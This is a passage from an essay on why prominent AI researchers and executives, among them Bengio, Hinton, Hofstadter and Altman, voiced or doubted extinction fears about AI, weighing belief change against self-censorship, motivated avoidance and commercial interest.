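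Bengio then read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication in 2019. In his August 2023 essay, he writes that he understood Russell's argument intellectually but had not digested what it meant emotionally for himself and his career. He was, as he put it, looking the other way, and still expected AI to turn out well with some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on autonomous weapons.

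When ChatGPT appeared, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes. GPT-4 then made visible progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had considered the main gap in existing systems. As far as he could tell, its designers had changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also spent more than two years on his own method for closing that gap. He reasoned that if scale was closing part of it and a method like his might close the rest, human-level AI could no longer be decades or centuries away. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that it would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

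Bengio's change would be a case of preference falsification only if he had feared a catastrophe in 2018 while telling Ford that he did not. His 2014 emails to his students make that unlikely. His position was also no safer in early 2023 than before, and he had never taken a job in industry because, he told Time, "I want to be free in what I do".

The obstacle he describes was internal. He writes that accepting the conclusion meant questioning the value of his work and his picture of himself as someone who did good. Those doubts would have hurt just as much if nobody else had ever learned of them, so his reluctance looks like motivated avoidance rather than preference falsification.

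Avoidance may not be the whole explanation either. A researcher who sincerely expects a danger in fifty years has an ordinary reason to work on something else. But Russell answers this in his book by asking whether people would put off preparing for an asteroid due to strike the Earth in 2069. Bengio had followed the argument and mentions no fault in it, yet he went on feeling good about his research. The distant date seems to have made it easy not to dwell on the danger, and once ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to expect it sooner, he could no longer put it aside. He read more about AI safety that spring and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

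His private life may also have played a part. The essay mentions that he often thought about his grandson, who was then 20 months old and had been born about a year before ChatGPT came out. The boy would be in his twenties at the end of a 20-year forecast, which may have changed what such a forecast meant to his grandfather.

Bengio also wrote about avoidance to help explain why colleagues still disagreed with him. A sceptic could fairly reply that she has thought the matter through and remains unconvinced. Bengio concedes that psychological biases probably affect both sides, himself included.

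### Hofstadter's two fears

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, said in a podcast interview in the summer of 2023 that he thought about AI every day and expected it to eclipse humanity. Many listeners were surprised, because he was known for ridiculing the shallowness of such systems. Only a year earlier, he had described in an *Economist* article how GPT-3 gave a date in response to the question of when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

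Douglas Hofstadter has long been frightened of AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and his former doctoral student, opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with a 2014 meeting at Google, where he told the company's AI researchers that he was terrified. By her account, they were baffled. He feared that machines would succeed at music, humour and creative thought by fairly simple means, and that the things he most valued in the human mind would turn out to be shallow. He was not afraid that machines would kill people. A program that composed convincing imitations of Chopin had shaken him badly.

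Hofstadter had already voiced fear about AI before his 2023 warning. In 2000 he organised a public debate at Stanford University on whether robots would replace humanity, and in 2014 he told the people most likely to disagree with him that he was "terrified". His 2023 fear, that machines would soon surpass people altogether, depended on how fast AI was improving, and he said that the recent pace had overturned his beliefs. Nothing in his position had changed that would have made it easier to speak. He was 78, held a senior post at Indiana University and worked for no AI company.

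### Researchers who had already spoken

Some of the people who gave warnings in 2023 had been giving them for years. Russell and Peter Norvig asked what would happen if AI succeeded in the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, and Bengio's August essay ends with nearly the same question. Russell was concerned about what would follow if machines became very capable, whatever the method. In the interview with Ford, he called the idea of building a factory by deep learning alone "a complete pipe dream", but he also predicted that an AI able to read better than a kindergarten child would quickly go far beyond anything a human being had ever done.

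Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer for the website LessWrong in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. He said the chance of human extinction soon after human-level AI arrived might be 5 per cent or 50 per cent, and that nobody had a good estimate. According to The New Yorker, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the sellers required that Google not use the work for espionage or defence and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer to its goal.

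Sam Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He was then running a start-up investment firm, and OpenAI did not yet exist. That May he sent Elon Musk a private email, which later became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In it he concluded that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. His private and public views therefore seem to have matched in 2015.

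Altman was more guarded as the head of a company. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the line from Altman's 2015 blog post, suggested that he might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. At the hearing, he may have been avoiding the word "extinction" in front of legislators, or he may have answered the question as the senator had framed it. He can hardly have hoped to conceal what he wrote in 2015, since anyone could look it up.

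In May 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander published a list of AI researchers who had expressed concern about AI risk, to answer the claim that only outsiders such as Musk and Hawking took it seriously. He named Russell, Legg, Marcus Hutter, Murray Shanahan and Richard Sutton, among others. He also quoted sceptics, and said the two camps wanted almost the same thing, which was for a few bright people to start working on the problem and for nobody to panic.

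Alexander drew on public statements, so his list shows that established scientists could voice the concern in 2015, but not who was keeping quiet. It also mixes different attitudes, since someone can believe that people will lose control of AI without fearing it. Sutton told The New Yorker that human-like AI had a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 10 per cent chance of never arriving, and he expected that people would not control it. He has since argued that humanity should accept such AI as its successor.

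The same article suggests that researchers with moderate views might have found it hardest to speak publicly, because Bostrom's book had polarised the debate. A growing number of researchers suspected that the long-term questions deserved attention but expected neither doom nor utopia. A researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent, the median in the AI Impacts surveys, would have belonged to this group. If she had said so, alarmists and sceptics might each have assumed that she was on the other side.

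### Testimony of hidden concern

The most direct evidence of preference falsification would be a researcher's admission that they had hidden a serious concern. Krueger admits to lying low as a new student in 2013, but he had stopped hiding his fears by the following year. His account is therefore evidence of the pressure on students, but the events of 2023 can't explain why he became open about his fears.

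In a 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, Hinton repeated that people on a company's payroll censor themselves. He thought that many people in big companies were downplaying the risks in public, although he named Demis Hassabis as someone who understood them and wanted to act. But he called the story of an honest scientist who had to leave Google to tell the truth "a myth". He regretted not thinking about safety sooner, which he hadn't done because he had always assumed there would be plenty of time once the technology worked. This suggests that he had not been secretly worried for years.

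The other witnesses, Hendrycks and Jacob Coxon, described the private fears of people they did not name. Few first-hand admissions may exist even if concealment was common, because a researcher who made one would have to explain why she had misled the public and continued the work. If she ran a company, she might also face legal scrutiny. Embarrassment does not stop everyone, however. In 2015, Hinton told a reporter that he was pursuing research he felt hopeless about because he enjoyed it. By 2026, when more than a thousand employees had signed a statement of concern, an ordinary engineer could have admitted to an old, private worry without much risk. If many engineers had hidden such worries, their accounts should become easier to find.

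### Hindsight, tidy stories and famous people

People who describe a past change of mind tend to make it more orderly than it was. Bengio published two accounts of his, about two months apart. In the June FAQ, he said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20, and he called the new range a 95 per cent confidence interval. In August, he gave the old estimate as decades to centuries and his confidence in the new one as 90 per cent. Most of this is ordinary imprecision, but the lower end of the old range matters. Someone who thought in 2019 that superhuman AI might be only 20 years away had less excuse for ignoring Russell than someone who expected it to take centuries, so the shorter estimate makes the case for motivated avoidance stronger.

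Journalists also simplify these accounts. Time describes Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT as "visceral", but in his own essay he describes looking for its mistakes and only gradually becoming impressed. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never told anyone that.

Bengio also told Time that he and Hinton had reached very similar conclusions without talking to each other. Two experts who change their minds independently in the same few months are probably responding to the same evidence, which would strengthen the case for belief change. Bengio and Hinton do seem to have become alarmed separately. However, in his essay Bengio credits a talk Hinton gave in May with explaining why human-level systems would soon become superhuman, so by August their accounts were no longer independent.

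The hindsight errors that Fischhoff studied would lead people to remember worrying earlier than they did. Hinton and Bengio both give the less flattering account that they were slow to worry, and their interviews from 2015 and 2018 broadly match what they said later. Few other researchers left a comparable record, because reporters rarely ask postdoctoral researchers about human extinction.

Fame distorts the sample in another way, because famous scientists were the best protected against ridicule and dismissal and so the least likely to need to hide a concern. Even if none of them hid anything, many junior researchers might have. The sample also leaves out most of those who studied GPT-4 closely and stayed calm, since few of them have had reason to publish anything about not changing their minds.

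### The cases compared

| Person | Earlier record | Stated reason for change | Change in circumstances | Best-fitting explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | In 2015, expected AI no sooner than 2070 and doubted that people could control it | Digital systems may learn better than brains, so AI could surpass people within 5 to 20 years | Left Google in 2023, after his view had changed | Belief change about timing, with some self-censorship for a year at most |
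| Bengio | In 2018, called the danger science fiction; then accepted Russell's argument but did not act on it | ChatGPT and GPT-4 made human-level AI seem much closer | None at work; a grandchild born about a year before ChatGPT | Motivated avoidance, which a change of belief brought to an end |
| Hofstadter | In 2014, told Google researchers that he was terrified AI would make human creativity look shallow | AI improved far faster than he had thought possible | None | Belief change, added to an older fear that he had expressed openly |
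| Russell | Raised the question in 1995 and gave warnings from 2013 | No change in 2023 | None | Open concern throughout |
| Legg | In 2011, called AI his number one risk for the century | No change in 2023 | Became a Google employee in 2014 | Open concern throughout |
| Altman | In 2015, called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity | No change in 2023 | Went from investor to head of OpenAI | Open concern, perhaps in milder words once he ran a company |
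| Krueger | Hid his fears briefly in 2013, then argued for them openly | No change in 2023 | Went from student to professor | Short self-censorship, over long before 2023 |

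## Pressure to sound worried, and doubts left unspoken

In 2013, David Krueger stood out in Bengio's research group because he feared AI. Ten years later, a student there who thought the danger imaginary would have been disagreeing with Bengio, who had just described it to the US Senate. Kuran's theory applies to both students, because people may hide whichever view has become awkward to express. The warnings of 2023 may have freed some researchers to speak while leading others to hide their doubts or sign statements they only half believed.

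Alarm had become respectable. Two weeks after the extinction statement, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) contrasted the chief executives' fear with the view of LeCun, who called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous".

### The quiet majority

Chris Manning, who studies natural-language processing at Stanford, thought the public was hearing from the wrong people. Ng (2023) reports in *Existential Risk?* that Manning described a "large, quiet majority" in the field who were busy building useful software, did not share the fear of extinction, and believed people could mitigate the risks. LeCun has made similar claims about what the field believes.

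Hendrycks had said that many researchers were privately worried, and he and Manning could both be right. In the 2022 survey of Manning's field, 36 per cent of respondents thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, which is many people but well short of a majority.

The majority Manning described may have kept quiet for reasons other than fear. Kyunghyun Cho, an associate professor at New York University, gave some in an interview with VentureBeat. He complained that talk of extinction was "sucking the air out of the room", but he never signed petitions and could not imagine writing one for the other side. He said it would be ridiculous to publish a letter declaring that there was "absolutely no way" a rogue AI would turn everyone into paperclips. He also avoided saying how large he thought the risk was, because he did not consider himself an authority on it.

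Cho's reasons are modesty and a sense of the absurd, but they have the same effect on outsiders as fear would. People who think a danger deserves priority can say so in one sentence and collect signatures, while those who think it deserves little attention have no obvious sentence to sign. A newspaper reader in June 2023 therefore saw more than 350 names on a statement calling for priority and no opposing list.

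Few sceptics seem to have said that they suffered for their doubts. Cho, who had studied under Bengio, disagreed with him in public and mentioned no penalty. LeCun told an interviewer for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, "I could stay silent, but it's not so much my style." Both were established scientists, however, and a doctoral student might have felt less free. LeCun compared the worriers to an "apocalyptic cult". In a post of 31 October 2023 reproduced by DailyAI, Hinton replied to people who wanted companies to publish their models by sarcastically proposing to publish the designs of nuclear weapons too, to make them safer. A student who read both remarks would know how either man might treat her if she disagreed with him. Krueger admits that he hid his fears for a while, but no well-known sceptic seems to have described hiding doubts after 2023.

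Ng's doubts look like a considered opinion. In June he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio and felt obliged to understand their fear, so he planned to talk to people who shared it. That autumn he described those conversations in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. People had told him that someone might use AI to make a biological weapon, or that an AI might inadvertently wipe out humanity, as humans have wiped out other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and said they came down to "it could happen". He wrote that he could not prove them wrong, any more than he could prove that radio signals from Earth would not lead hostile aliens here.

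### What a company might gain from fear

Critics suspected that company leaders had chosen to sound worried because it was good for business. They reasoned that a product that might end the world must be powerful, which appeals to customers and investors. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The columnist Brian Merchant had made the same point about Altman in March, according to Government Technology's *Risk of Extinction from AI?*. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to someone who shouts "hold me back" before a fight he does not intend to start, but told Popular Science that most of them meant well.

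Ng and LeCun were more worried about regulatory capture, which happens when companies get governments to write rules that suit them. Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning published models that anyone can use and change. He said fear of extinction had become "a weapon for lobbyists", some of whom wanted governments to require a licence for large models. If the tests and legal work for a licence cost $20 million, a company that spends $1 billion on a model would pay 2 per cent more, but a university group that gives its model away could not afford to publish it.

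Large companies did have reason to fear competition from open-source developers. DailyAI quotes a leaked Google memo from earlier in 2023, whose writer complained that these developers were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. On 29 October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this and that his company was not seeking regulatory capture.

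Other critics thought the warnings distracted people from harms the companies were already causing. Ng argued that while regulators worried about AI launching nuclear weapons, they were not passing laws on privacy, transparency or monopoly, which might have cost technology companies money.

Researchers and campaigners outside the companies could gain too. Ng listed speaking fees and donations to nonprofits, although he did not doubt that many worried people were sincere. VentureBeat noted that the Center for AI Safety received over 90 per cent of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donors belong to the effective altruism movement. The movement's supporters try to do the most good they can with their money, and many prioritise preventing human extinction. An essay in Schneier on Security (2023) blamed a wealthy technology elite, some of them effective altruists, for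 amplifying talk of doom. Such funding could reward researchers for sounding worried, but donors who already fear extinction would also naturally fund people who agree with them.

### How well the charge fits the signatories

Hinton answered Ng in a post quoted by Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023). If the fear of extinction was a conspiracy by large technology companies, he wrote, it was odd that he had left one of them to speak about it. LeCun seems to have accepted that Hinton and Bengio were sincere, since he told Hinton that they were "inadvertently helping" the lobbyists. This doesn't refute the charge against the companies, but that charge cannot explain why the two most prominent academics in the 2023 wave spoke. Many other signatories were professors with no AI product to sell. They might have gained some attention or funding, but not the advantage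 over competitors that Ng described.

The dates of the warnings also count against a purely commercial motive for some of the executives. Shane Legg gave his in 2011, and Altman gave his in early 2015, before OpenAI existed. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* also quotes Altman as saying that June that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

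As OpenAI grew, Altman became more cheerful. In November 2023 he said that he did not think everyone would go extinct and that "we're heading towards the best world ever", and his September 2024 essay on the future of AI did not mention extinction. Amodei, who according to Obsolete is more worried than Altman, published a long essay in October 2024 on how well things could go, partly because he disliked his reputation as a "doomer". If expressing fear had been the best way to promote their companies, both men would probably have done it more as they had more to sell.

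A cynic could also explain this by Altman's changing business needs. In 2015 he needed money and engineers, and some of the people who could provide them were afraid of AI. His email to Elon Musk that May matched his public statements, but Musk was rich and shared the fear, so the email is not clear evidence of Altman's private view. By late 2023 Altman needed business customers, who prefer a reliable supplier.

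The bosses of larger companies mostly said the opposite of what the publicity theory predicts. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told Wired in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. In a 2016 interview, Mark Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. Obsolete also cites a book by journalist Cade Metz that describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg, supported by LeCun and other researchers he had brought, tried to persuade Musk to stop raising the alarm. Zuckerberg did not want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm.

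A reader of the Obsolete article suggested that companies might talk about risk differently because they sell different things. OpenAI charges for access to models it keeps secret, so it gains if governments think published models are dangerous, while Meta publishes its models and gains if governments don't think so. This is a better theory than a single industry-wide conspiracy, but it has exceptions. Fortune (2023) reported that Aidan Gomez, who ran Cohere, another developer of large models, told the Financial Times that he considered a takeover by superintelligent AI exceptionally improbable.

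In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed Senate Bill 1047, a proposed binding safety law in California, and the governor vetoed it. Companies that wanted regulation to hurt smaller rivals would have had some reason to support the bill, unless they were hoping for a more convenient one. The opposition also suggests that OpenAI's public calls for regulation had committed the company to little, as does signing a statement that makes no demands.

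Obsolete's writer asked an employee of a leading AI company whether its founders and their counterparts elsewhere took the danger seriously. The employee had discussed the subject with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings" and thought it was "usually quite a genuine concern". One unnamed employee is weak evidence, but the account covers what leaders said in private, which almost none of the critics could observe.

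The charge of self-interest is most plausible when a leader's statements changed along with their interests, as Altman's did, and it fits Hinton and Bengio poorly. A self-interested warning can also be sincere, since an executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and still be pleased when saying so impresses investors.

### Whittaker's complaint about Hinton

Meredith Whittaker said that Hinton had not supported her campaign against Project Maven, Google's contract to build machine-vision software for American military drones, or shown solidarity when younger colleagues such as Timnit Gebru took much greater risks. She made the criticism in *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, a Fast Company interview published the week Hinton's departure became public, and called his media appearances an "autumn-years redemption tour". Whittaker had left Google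 in 2019 after organising employees against the contract. She says that Google forced her out, but Google says that she chose to go.

Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed soon after Timnit Gebru, told Fortune (2023) that she was upset Geoffrey Hinton had not spoken out during his decade of influence there. She thought that being able to skip past the discrimination and abuse AI was already helping to spread was a privilege.

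Part of Whittaker's argument was that critics need to be safe before their criticism can achieve much, so senior employees who say nothing while a company punishes someone are "tacitly endorsing an environment that punishes people for raising concerns". In Granovetter's terms, a famous colleague might have lowered the threshold for everyone below him by speaking up.

Hinton did not respond to Fast Company's request for comment, but he had said on CNN that it was "easier to voice your concerns if you leave the company first" and that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied that leaving might be easier but was not more effective than organising with colleagues who could refuse to do the work.

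His answer explains why he waited to give a warning of his own, since he says he was not yet alarmed in 2019 or 2020. It does not explain why he did not help his colleagues. He could have defended their right to criticise the company without sharing their opinions, let alone fearing extinction.

Google evidently tolerated Hinton's talk of extinction better than opposition to its business. Whittaker's campaign threatened a contract, and she said she had expected the result: "You don't mess with the money like that and not get pushed out." Among machine-learning researchers, however, talk of extinction drew mockery, while bias in algorithms was an established subject. Whether an employee had more to fear from her manager or her peers could therefore depend on which risk she raised.

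Who is speaking also matters. Whittaker noted that many of the people punished for early warnings were women, particularly women who weren't white, and that people then listened to a "father" of the field. In Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), Gebru said she used to see only four or five Black people at large AI conferences. Someone in such a visible minority probably starts with less of what Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit.

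Hinton differed from Gebru and Whittaker in fame, age, sex and wealth as well as in the risk he named, so their cases cannot show which difference mattered most. A better comparison would be a junior employee who warned of extinction without blaming her company, or a Turing Award winner who campaigned against one of his employer's contracts.

### What employers and governments reward in 2026

The pressure has changed direction more than once since 2023. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after Altman had boasted about it, and many users were disappointed. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes how GPT-5's bugs seemed to weaken the case of people who expected dangerous AI soon, while a rival camp complained that progress was too slow. A year later, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and several chief executives were asking for a slowdown. A researcher who put the risk of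 extinction at 5 per cent throughout might have sounded alarmist in the autumn of 2025 and complacent in September 2026.

The same researcher would sound more or less worried about AI risk depending on where she worked. An Anthropic employee who thinks the danger is exaggerated now disagrees with her chief executive. At a company that wants the American government's goodwill, she may find it prudent to sound optimistic, because President Donald Trump has rejected calls to slow down AI development. Professors who depend on grants have to consider which of these views their funders share.

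Some doubters at companies where worry is the norm still speak under their own names. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic published his doubts beside his signature on the July 2026 statement, although colleagues who had the same doubts may have signed without commenting.

LeCun has since left Meta, so his case can be compared with Hinton's. While he worked there, his opinions suited his employer. On 31 October 2023 he praised a large technology company, evidently his own, for publishing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". If Meta had been the reason for his scepticism, he might have softened after leaving. But in May 2026 he told Axios that the executives' predictions of mass unemployment were wrong and "extremely destructive", Fortune (2026) reported. "Don't listen to CEOs," he said, because they had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell".

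He was also troubled by reports of high-school students becoming depressed after reading that AI would cause human extinction. Ng had made a similar complaint in 2023 about pupils avoiding careers in AI. Ng's example came from a teaching company that his investment firm, AI Fund, had backed, so he had a commercial interest too. Both men have been consistent, which suggests that they believe what they say, just as Legg's early warning suggests that he did.

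### How to detect an exaggerated warning

A signatory has overstated her concern if she would give a milder answer in confidence. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can honestly sign the extinction statement, so the test would be whether a signatory privately denies that preventing extinction should be a priority. The statement understated the concern of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued that AI would probably kill everyone. He told Fast Company that it sounded true whether one thought the problem was more or less under control or needed "a vast desperate effort".

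The nearest thing to such a test is a study of people who signed the pause letter. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. A large majority of those who responded did not expect the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter described, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

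These signatories had signed the letter mainly to make developers, regulators and the public pay attention. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Their behavior is closer to the tactical exaggeration Rasmusen described than to preference falsification, because they wanted to influence a decision and did not mention pressure from colleagues. They also weren't hiding much, since most let the students print their doubts beside their names. But a reader who assumed that every signatory feared extinction would have overestimated how many did.

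The study was student coursework and was not peer reviewed, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. All the participants read and approved what the students wrote about them, so most of their answers were also public views.

Nobody seems to have published a confidential survey of the people who signed the extinction statement. The AI Impacts surveys come close, but their published results do not separate signatories from other researchers. If a future round asked respondents whether they had signed, AI Impacts could compare the two groups without naming anyone. A list experiment could test for hidden doubt as well as hidden fear, using "AI poses no serious risk of human extinction" as the sensitive statement. If more people agreed with it on the list than when asked openly, some researchers would be sounding more worried than they are. Company leaders are too few and too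 recognisable for either method, so evidence about them will probably have to come from private messages that become public in court, as Altman's email to Musk did.
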